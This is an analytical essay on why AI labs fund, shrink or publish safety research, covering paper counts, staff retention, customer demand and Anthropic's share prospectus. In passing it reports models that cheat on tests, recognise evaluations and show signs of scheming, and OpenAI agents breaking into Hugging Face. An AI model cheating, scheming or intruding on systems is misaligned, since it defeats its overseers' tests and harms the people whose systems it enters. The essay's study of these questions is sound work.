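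In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, offers new evidence for the ambitious side. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to have several unrelated meanings, at least in the image network where researchers first studied them. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He thinks people can now understand most neurons in language models too. He presents his view as a working hypothesis. If he is right, the disappointing results came partly from trying to untangle networks that were not very tangled, and the original goal is more realistic than DeepMind's team believed.

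Anthropic has also returned to studying individual neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a Fellows project from November, tested them as detectors of harmful text. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had, but were more useful for investigating how a model had changed. Several methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it, and the neurons helped show how. A company that relied on those methods would want to know this, so understanding a mechanism can have a near-term use even when it does not produce the best detector.

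### Commercial pressure, disappointing results or powerful AI soon?

These three causes would each favour different projects:

| Cause | Projects that should survive | Projects that should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure | tools that improve a model, cut its costs, help release it or attract customers | tests for faults that no customer would notice |
| Disappointing results | methods that beat simpler ones, whether their use is near or distant | methods that keep losing |
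| Belief that powerful AI is near | anything that helps before it arrives | slow projects, even successful ones |

DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders, published the disappointing results and cut back the work. Those results explain why the team retreated from the method, but not why it turned to near-term problems. It could have moved to another ambitious method, such as designing models to be readable, so something else must have made near-term problems more attractive.

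One possible reason is the belief that powerful AI is near. DeepMind's team thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to favour work that would be useful by then. It also wrote that it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so by its own account this belief was not essential. The belief may matter more at Anthropic. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months runs from mid-2027 to mid-2028, which overlaps with Amodei's 2027 target for interpretability. However, Anthropic still does some basic science on how models think, which a team in a desperate hurry would probably cut.

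The growing capability of models explains both changes better. DeepMind's researchers wrote that models now cheat, recognise tests and show signs of scheming, so the team can study these behaviours, which it once had to imagine, in real systems. Anthropic's team has real incidents to investigate, and neither team's reason depends on a forecast.

In their posts, the teams gave safety reasons for the changes, not commercial ones. This is weak evidence, because employees would be unlikely to announce that their managers had told them to help sell a product. The teams' choice of projects is better evidence. In his 2025 essay, Amodei argued that companies don't use AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A team looking for sales would therefore try to explain or guarantee a model's decisions for banks and similar customers,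 but neither team named this among its new priorities.

The timing also fits the commercial explanation poorly. Anthropic depends on selling its models, while Google has other income, but Google DeepMind's team changed direction about a year before Anthropic's. The test-aware models also appeared before both announcements, so both teams already had a scientific reason to change.

Still, "useful for safety work today" and "useful for sales" overlap in several projects:

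| Project | Use in current safety work | Possible value to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes for harmful requests | detect misuse | direct, as a cheap filter for a model on sale |
| Stopping Sonnet 4.5 from suspecting a test | makes a safety test informative again | direct but limited, as part of a release audit |
| Natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6 | find suspicions that Claude does not voice | direct but limited, as part of a release audit |
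| Investigating Claude's cyber incidents | finds the cause | indirect, by reassuring customers and governments |
| Searching for a planted secret goal | practice for finding real ones | none evident |

The probes have the clearest product value. Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful, and after the autoencoders did poorly, they recommended probes as a way to monitor frontier models with little compute. The failed safety experiment thus made the research useful to a product, and Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have since helped build detectors for misuse of Gemini.

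Commercial interest does not always favour quick applications either. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That work was an attempt to revive the ambitious programme, though OpenAI may also have wanted the tools Goodfire makes with customers.

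## Do labs publish less safety research where products gain little?

They mostly do. In the main count of their papers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published little on safety topics that would not improve a product, with interpretability as the large exception. But researchers with no product to sell neglect some of the same topics, so low product value may not be the reason.

### Eighty papers sorted by topic

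In 2024 Delaney and colleagues tried to measure which kinds of safety research the three labs favoured. They collected papers from the labs' websites, then searched a public archive for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the labs. They sorted each paper into the one category that best fitted its title and abstract. They also judged how each kind of research would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its AI systems, which is the closest of the three to product value.

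The safety by design category covers building AI by new methods that allow stronger safety guarantees. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Model organisms are simple models that researchers deliberately build with a fault, such as deceptiveness. Control means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned.

| Category | Papers | Expected benefit to products | Expected change in the labs' effort |
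|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | large for methods like RLHF | no large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | indirect, possibly significant | no large fall |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | allows use in riskier settings | no large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | may show how to make models more capable | no large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | may make systems less useful | some growth |
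| Honesty | 3 | large | some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | none soon | little growth |
| Unlearning | 2 | none, except by allowing wider use | some growth |
| Model organisms | 1 | little | little growth |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | valuable as AI agents spread | little growth |
| Control | 0 | none, except by allowing wider use | some growth |

Research on power-seeking, safety by design, unlearning, model organisms and control would do little for a product. These five areas had eight papers in total, a tenth of all the papers counted. The commercial-demand explanation predicts a low share like this.

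Other rows fit it less well. Interpretability had 19 papers, although its benefits are indirect. Honesty had only three, the same as power-seeking, even though Delaney and colleagues thought honesty research would be extremely valuable to companies. Research on interactions between AI systems had none, partly because of the search rules. DeepMind had a multi-agent research team and had published tests of cooperation between AI systems, but titles such as *Melting Pot 2.0* contained none of the search terms.

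The same three people counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the judgements are not independent of the counts. Their predictions are a fairer test. They expected companies to avoid research on model organisms because news of deliberately misaligned models could alarm the public, and because a company that knew of a fault might more easily be found negligent. But by mid-2026, staff at all three labs were offering to mentor outside researchers on model organisms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly assessment of AI companies. Mentoring takes little effort, so this is modest evidence. Control research did grow, as they had predicted, and Google DeepMind now has a group working on it. But they had expected it to grow if outside researchers showed that control was promising, which is more a scientific reason than a commercial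 one.

### Companies compared with universities

If product value explains which topics labs neglect, universities should neglect those topics less. Strauss and colleagues compared companies and universities using 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from a public research database and the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. The five companies they studied were the three labs, Microsoft and Meta. They used a keyword search and an OpenAI language model to find the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used the model to sort those papers into eight categories. For most comparisons, they credited each institution according to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

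The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, most of it before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Safety still made up 16 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety research as a whole.

They found that only 4 percent of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those not about safety, dealt with high-stakes problems of deployed systems, compared with 6 percent for universities. That difference is small given how much the two groups' incentives differ, but there are larger differences between topics. The percentages below are the paper's counts divided by each group's total.

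| Topic | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | University papers | Share of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, and gave misinformation about a third of the universities' share. Customers notice at once when a model invents facts or writes broken code, while misinformation mostly harms other people. This difference between topics is better evidence for the commercial-demand explanation than the overall gap of two percentage points.

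The topic counts come from keywords, however, and many of the papers are not about safety. Only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical papers counted as safety research. The rest may be about using AI in a bank or a hospital, so those two rows are weak evidence of attention to risk.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and the labs' concern with existential risk. People who share that concern see the model itself as the main danger, so they study its possible autonomy before they study how products affect users. Founders with those beliefs might neglect misinformation even if they had nothing to sell.

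Conference papers also suggest that the neglect goes beyond companies. *Brainrot* (2026) found 10 papers on threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills, among 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. Both companies and universities around the world publish at these conferences.

A topic can also be popular or neglected because of the research itself. Delaney and colleagues thought interpretability might suit universities well, since researchers can improve its methods without the largest models and publish the results easily. Those advantages may attract researchers at the labs too. Delaney and colleagues counted agent foundations, the attempt to define ideas such as agency and intelligence mathematically, as a form of safety by design. They noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long associated with agent foundations, had moved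 away from it because it doubted the work would produce significant results in time, even though the institute had no product to protect. Similar doubts may explain why the labs published only two papers on safety by design.

### Counts of papers and staff in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's count of safety papers runs to the end of May 2026 and extends a list that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled up to July 2025 for his project AI Lab Watch. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It leaves out work on hallucinations and on making models more capable, so it is closer to long-horizon research than the sample Strauss and colleagues used. But it includes tests of dangerous capabilities, which labs also need for their releases.

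| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

Anthropic published nearly three times as many of these papers in 2025 as in 2023, while its sales grew. Its output should have fallen if rising commercial pressure crowded out this research. OpenAI's total fell by a quarter from 2024 to 2025. At the pace of the first five months, the 2026 totals would be about 19 for Anthropic, 17 for Google DeepMind and 12 for OpenAI, so none of the three appears to be giving up this research. These numbers are small enough that a few papers could change the trends.

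Paper counts are also a poor guide to what the labs were funding at the time. OpenAI's count was highest in 2024, the year it closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, and some of that year's papers came from research the Superalignment team had done before it closed. Google DeepMind's count fell from 2023 to 2024 while its alignment team grew by more than a third.

Staff numbers would be better evidence, but labs rarely give them. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on their safety research teams, with immediate product safety counted separately from forward-looking research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, reporting more than ten people, all working on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without saying how large they were. Two years after closing Superalignment, OpenAI reported work on mechanistic interpretability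 and automating alignment.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough outside estimate of the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, her figures were about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where Daniel Kokotajlo had counted only about 16 people working on AGI safety in August 2024. OpenAI may have hired many more since, but much of the gap probably comes from what each of them counted as safety. Olson's estimate suggests that safety is a small part of these companies, but it does not show how many safety staff work on current products and how many on future risks, which a test of the commercial-demand explanation requires.

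Most public figures on spending are for grants to outsiders. The Future of Life Institute lists $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. This money supports long-term work that mostly wouldn't appear in a count of papers by the labs' own staff.

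### Problems with counting papers

Paper counts ignore how much work each paper took, which can range from a month for two people to a year for a large team. Anthropic's 2024 study of the features inside Claude had 26 authors but counts the same as a short paper by two. Counts can also miss important papers. InstructGPT is the clearest case of alignment research that improved a product, and its paper has 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit that paper and include only OpenAI's earlier announcement of the work.

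Unpublished research could change these conclusions more. Delaney and colleagues thought labs were especially likely to withhold research on robustness, because it might help attackers. Google DeepMind's alignment team keeps most of its work on product safeguards private. If labs mainly withhold work of this kind, long-horizon research is a smaller share of all their safety research than of their published papers, and their real priorities fit the commercial-demand explanation better than their papers do. If companies also hide embarrassing findings about their products, as Strauss and colleagues suspect, the gaps in research on deployed systems are smaller than they appear from published work.

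Some categories also combine product work with long-horizon research. Delaney and colleagues' largest category, human feedback, looks like the most commercial, but it includes debate and OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment as well as RLHF. They did not say how many of the category's 31 papers were of each kind. If, hypothetically, ten were long-horizon work, the share of papers close to RLHF would fall from 39 percent to 26 percent. Strauss and colleagues' alignment category also covers both making models helpful and studying whether they deceive people or seek power, so a rise in alignment papers could mean more product work or more long-horizon research.

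Companies' own labels are no more precise. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications. It found that the web articles group many different concerns under "AI safety", while the publications fall into more distinct subjects.

Finally, one productive team can dominate a count. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers. Removing those 12 changes the result considerably:

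- with them, interpretability has 19 of 80 papers, or 24 percent
- without them, it has 7 of 68, or 10 percent

The source attributes "12 out of the 17 papers" in this category to Anthropic, but elsewhere gives the category's total as 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, in which a coding error had dropped some papers. If both extra papers were Anthropic's, the category's share without Anthropic's work would be 5 of 66, or 8 percent.

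OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published only five to seven interpretability papers in 31 months. This is close to what the commercial-demand explanation predicts for research with indirect benefits. Anthropic is the main exception, since it published the most even though it depends more on selling its models than Google does.

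## Does safety research pay for itself through hiring and retention?

A small safety team could pay for itself by helping a lab hire and keep staff, but there is little evidence that any lab has kept a team for this reason. The benefit can cover the cost only if some researchers choose a lab partly because it funds safety research. Those researchers must also be expensive to replace, and they must either do work that helps the lab's products or attract colleagues who do.

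The high cost of replacing people is the easiest part of the argument to support. Axios reported that Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer and part of his team from Character.ai, and he still left for OpenAI. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2026) found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2 percent of staff at six AI labs, a larger share than at the big technology companies.

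### Who moved, and why

The most damaging departures were probably those of Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was already funding safety research, but that did not persuade the founders to stay. Nolan also reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

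Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 over its priorities and his team's shortage of compute, and joined Anthropic the same month. He wrote on X that he would continue the superalignment mission at Anthropic, so OpenAI lost both a research programme and its leader to a competitor.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on ChatGPT, also left for Anthropic in August. He wrote on X that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, but that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He left Anthropic about six months later. His case suggests that safety research can attract valuable employees without necessarily retaining them.

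Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI and founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. He had already lost most of his influence at OpenAI, so his departure is weak evidence about whether more safety funding would have kept him.

Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic in November 2025, helping to design Claude's character and constitution. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he studied the risk that AI systems might seek power or scheme against their developers. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he had valued having time there to work out what he thought about AI, and a team that tried to explain its views well enough for people who did not trust it to check them. A company that needs to protect its secrets will find both hard to offer. He also valued the direct path from research to impact, which a lab can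 offer too. Hiring him is the kind of hire that would make safety research pay for itself, since a specialist in long-term risk now helps to shape a product.

A reputation for safety can also lead staff to leave a lab, because researchers who join for safety may judge the company more strictly than those who join for the pay. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, which cited the Wall Street Journal. He resigned in September over safety concerns. He told the Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

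### Retention figures

SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to count how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favor.

Better data on researchers came out in August 2026. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and compared each company's hires with its departures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results.

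| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

SignalFire invests in AI companies and promotes the database behind its report as an advantage over other investors, so it has a reason to publish striking results. LinkedIn profiles can also be wrong or out of date. The bigger problem is that the figures are old. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic's 80 percent retention rate covers people hired from 2021 to early 2023. Anthropic was still small then, so the figure describes a very different workforce from the 5,300 people it employed by late 2026. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention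 rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI was hard to assess because they were small and young.

Zeki's ratios have another weakness, which is that fast hiring raises them even if just as many people leave. Its growth rates allow a rough correction:

departures per 100 staff = growth per 100 staff ÷ (hires per departure − 1)

Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by an average of 152 percent a year since 2022, and OpenAI's by 97 percent. Dividing those rates by the 2025 ratios of 21 and 4.7 gives about 7 departures a year for every 100 staff at Anthropic and 21 at OpenAI. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. SignalFire's two-year figures imply yearly losses of about 11 per 100 at Anthropic and 18 at OpenAI. The two firms that compiled the figures counted different groups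 of people, but both found that Anthropic kept its staff better.

For comparison, twelve large technology companies lost about 9 percent of their engineers, according to SignalFire's 2026 report. Anthropic's retention therefore looks normal for a successful technology company, while OpenAI's looks poor. The report included no new retention figures for individual labs.

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median Anthropic employee had been there for about nine months (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026)). This is almost no evidence of how well the company retains people, because if a workforce grows by 152 percent a year, half its members will have arrived in the last nine months even if nobody ever leaves.

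None of these sources counted safety researchers separately. Google DeepMind is still a useful test because it kept its alignment team throughout. It made about 12 hires per departure in the second quarter of 2023 but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Keeping long-horizon safety research did not prevent that decline.

### Pay, shares, models and colleagues

High pay attracts some researchers. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year before Zeki's study, 21 percent went to Meta, which was making cash-heavy offers, compared with 25 percent to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. In 2025 Amodei refused to match Meta's offers to Anthropic employees because, he said, it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. OODA Loop reported that he said employees were staying anyway. If so, something besides salary was keeping them. Some retention at rival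 companies may be due to the strict noncompete agreements that Fortune (2025) reported they were using.

Shares are a stronger rival explanation. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion in shares, or some $44 million each, at the price set for its stock market listing in November 2026. The average is misleading because at least 400 early employees held $100 million or more. Many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Employees who have yet to earn some of their shares have a good reason to stay, though limits on selling don't force anyone to. Wealth can also make it easier to leave, a possibility Palazzolo raised on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s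 IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

Money and concern about safety are especially hard to separate as motives at Anthropic. Many of its early employees came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and they might stay for their shares because they plan to give the money away.

SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to its culture, the autonomy it gives researchers, and Claude's popularity among developers. It did not mention safety research, but it also cited no survey of employees' reasons. Staff at Google DeepMind told Nolan that low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race had contributed to departures. A former engineer there said people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Zeki's researchers thought stricter publication rules might also have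 made the lab less attractive. These complaints suggest that research without a product helps to keep staff, even if it isn't about safety.

The case that safety research pays for itself is therefore stronger for hiring than for retention, and strongest for Anthropic's first years, when the company had no product and its shares were worth much less. The case may weaken as the company grows. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

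### How many researchers would a 50-person team have to keep?

Suppose each member of a 50-person safety team costs $1 million a year, the team uses $25 million of compute, and replacing a researcher elsewhere in the lab costs $3 million in recruiting, bonuses and lost work. All these figures are invented. The team breaks even if:

departures prevented each year = (pay + compute) ÷ cost of replacing one researcher = (50 + 25) ÷ 3 = 25

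The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Team's compute per year | Replacement costs $1 million | Replacement costs $3 million | Replacement costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| $25 million | 75 | 25 | 8 |
| $250 million | 300 | 100 | 30 |

If 10 percent of a lab's 2,000 other researchers and engineers leave each year, the team could plausibly prevent 25 departures, which would cut the rate to 8.75 percent. Preventing 100 would halve the rate, which is much harder to believe. A departure counts as prevented only if the person would have left had the lab closed the team. Keeping a member of the team counts only if that person also does work that the lab would otherwise have to hire someone for.

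According to SignalFire, Anthropic still had 13 more of every 100 hires after two years than OpenAI did. Among 2,000 recent hires, that would be 260 people, or 130 a year. If safety research accounted for a fifth of the difference, it would keep 26 people a year, just enough to cover the cost of the team in the example. But nobody has measured how much of the difference it accounts for.

AI may also change the cost of replacing researchers. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share offering that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If models can do more of the work, losing a researcher may matter less. But Anthropic also warned that misaligned models could undermine the research, and that risk would make people who can check it more valuable.

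Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that lets employees vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust that elects most of the board. The founders therefore have some reason to keep employees' confidence, even when replacements are easy to find.

### Why did OpenAI accept the departures?

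OpenAI could absorb the loss of its long-horizon safety researchers because there were few of them and it was hiring quickly. The researchers still on the Superalignment team when it closed equalled about 1.5 percent of OpenAI's workforce that October. OpenAI also hired from rivals, including Shazeer from Google and, according to Fortune (2026), Lia Guy from Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, despite the risk that this would drive others away.

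Keeping the Superalignment researchers would also have cost far more than their salaries, because they needed an amount of compute closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. A policy team like AGI Readiness was much cheaper, so OpenAI had a better reason to keep it for the sake of retention. OpenAI closed that team too, which suggests that managers either expected few other people to leave or did not consider the effect on retention.

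Letting the researchers leave may still have been a mistake. OpenAI's weaker retention probably hurt it a good deal, and the hiring totals do not show whether the new people were as capable as those who left. But even if it was a mistake, that would not show that OpenAI had expected to benefit from keeping safety researchers.

There is better evidence that managers expected safety research to help with hiring than with retention. OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment also advertised jobs, and Fore writes that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. A lab can get much of the recruiting benefit when it announces a safety team, but it has to pay for the team's compute for as long as the team exists. A manager who cared only about hiring would therefore have much more reason to start a programme like Superalignment than to keep it.

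## Does it pay for itself through customers and regulators?

Safety research that has no product to sell could still earn back its cost indirectly. A lab with a reputation for safety might win business customers who fear an expensive mistake. Research that officials can see might also earn a lab their trust, or some influence over the rules they write.

Anthropic is the best case to examine because it has made safety a larger part of its public image than its rivals have. In October 2026 it also filed a Form S-1, which companies must file before going public in the United States.

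### Safety in the share prospectus

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic links its unusual corporate structure to a commitment to AI safety. It gives its legal purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Safety was therefore part of what it offered investors. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to the company's brand and warned that a failure by one of its AI agents could damage business customers' trust.

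Later in its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. It also warned that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

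Precautions could also slow Anthropic down. In an amendment on 2 November, the company said it might "imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress in its own safety policy, which could trigger extra safety rules (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later, it said it had met the definition. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI starts improving itself. If so, any rule that slowed that work would hurt Anthropic commercially.

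Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If he is right, Anthropic expected investors to like its image as a safe company more than the sacrifices that safety requires.

None of this is good evidence about whether safety wins customers, which would have to come from the customers themselves. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) described an ordinary S-1 as part box-checking exercise and part sales pitch. A company lists possible harms partly to protect itself, since shareholders may sue over a danger it left out, and it doesn't have to say how likely each one is. Anthropic devoted 69,800 words to risks, about 30 percent of the document, which is long enough to mention almost everything that could affect a sale.

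### What buyers say

The only survey figures that put safety beside quality and price are two years old. Willison (2024) quoted them from a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. It asked organisations why they had moved to a new language model:

| Reason for moving | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | 46% |
| Price | 44% |
| Performance | 42% |
| Expanded capabilities | 41% |

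"Security and safety" ranks first, but it covers two different things. A bank that worries about leaks of its clients' data is asking about security, and research on whether a future model might deceive its developers doesn't address that worry. The four figures are also close together, and respondents could evidently give more than one reason. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe that safety sells. Menlo also reported that some of the companies that left OpenAI did so when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

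By contrast, in a later survey of 600 chief information officers by Dataiku and the Harris Poll, more than half said they had switched AI suppliers at least once, mainly to cut costs. Dataiku sells businesses AI software, including tools for managing several suppliers at once, so it has an interest in reporting that customers switch.

Price and quality can also be hard to tell apart. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed a typical business task for about $2.56, while the cheapest model took $5.83 to do the same, because it failed more often and each failure used up someone's time. A simple version of the calculation is:

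cost per completed task = (price of one attempt + chance of failure × cost of a failure) ÷ chance of success

As an invented example, suppose each failure wastes $10 of an employee's time. A model priced at $1 per attempt that succeeds 90 percent of the time costs (1 + 1) ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 per completed task. One priced at 20 cents that succeeds 60 percent of the time costs (0.2 + 4) ÷ 0.6, or $7. A cautious buyer would choose the first model without caring about its maker's reputation. Alignment methods such as RLHF may have helped make it reliable, but that is product value, which the commercial-demand explanation already covers.

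### What buyers do

Ramp, a corporate card provider, publishes figures on which AI suppliers its American business customers pay. The figures overrepresent technology firms and leave out many large companies, but they record payments rather than opinions.

In March 2026, Anthropic did best among the companies quickest to adopt AI. If safety attracted cautious firms, Anthropic should have done best among slow adopters. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) found that 66 percent of venture-backed firms paid for Anthropic's models and 59 percent for OpenAI's. Anthropic also led in software, finance and professional services, the three sectors that used AI most, while OpenAI led in all the others. Only the finance result could support the safety explanation, since financial firms face strict rules.

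Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, suggested another kind of reputation in *How did Anthropic do it?* He wondered whether choosing Claude had become a sign of identity, like the colour of a message bubble on an iPhone. He admitted that this sounded absurd for business software, but thought he saw signs of it in Ramp's data. If so, Anthropic's image does bring in money. But people who choose a brand to express their identity have little reason to ask how many researchers the company employs.

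The timing of Anthropic's growth is harder to explain by safety. The company's reputation for it changed little during 2026, while its sales changed a great deal:

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The first figure is Rijo's half-year total minus the second quarter. Mowshowitz blamed the slower third quarter on unpopular models, stronger competition and trouble over data retention. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in August that Anthropic had to keep user data from Fable, its most expensive model, for 30 days. The site quoted Kharazian, who attributed this requirement to regulators and thought that both it and Fable's price had hurt the model's sales.

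OpenAI's summer is an even better test, because the customers who cared most about safety had reason to leave. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. Its annualised revenue still rose 35 percent, to more than $40 billion, in the first part of the quarter, after it released GPT-5.6, according to a Financial Times story that Willison summarised. The better model raised revenue immediately, with no obvious loss from the break-in, though large firms can take months to change suppliers, so some of the damage may have come later.

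Customers sometimes turn against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy stances, product updates and billing changes (Ramp, 2026). Kharazian wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that the cost of switching between the two companies' coding models was minimal. A lab can therefore lose a customer it won by reputation as soon as a rival offers a better or cheaper product.

Reputation may matter more for the first contract than for later spending. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, probably because they had found more uses for the models.

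### How small a benefit would be enough?

The payoff from customers could be too small to see in any of these figures and still cover the cost. At the top advertised salary, a 100-person interpretability team would cost Anthropic $42.5 million a year before compute. If the company kept half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, a figure invented for the example, the team would have to bring in:

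extra sales needed = $42.5 million ÷ 0.5 = $85 million a year

Third-quarter revenue annualizes to about $68 billion, so this is roughly 0.13% of a year's revenue. Nine customers spending $10 million each would cover it, and Anthropic had about 250 customers that spent at least that much.

A manager who believed in this benefit could therefore easily defend the team. But nobody could check whether the manager was right, because a change of one-eighth of a percent is too small to distinguish from the effects of new models, price cuts and billing changes. The same calculation would justify almost any cheap team with a good public image, including Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed anyway. The assumed benefit therefore cannot explain why one lab keeps a team and another doesn't.

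### The dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reported that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a district court largely sided with the company and found that the government had retaliated against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

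The direct loss was small, because government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). The company was more worried about its other customers, and told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

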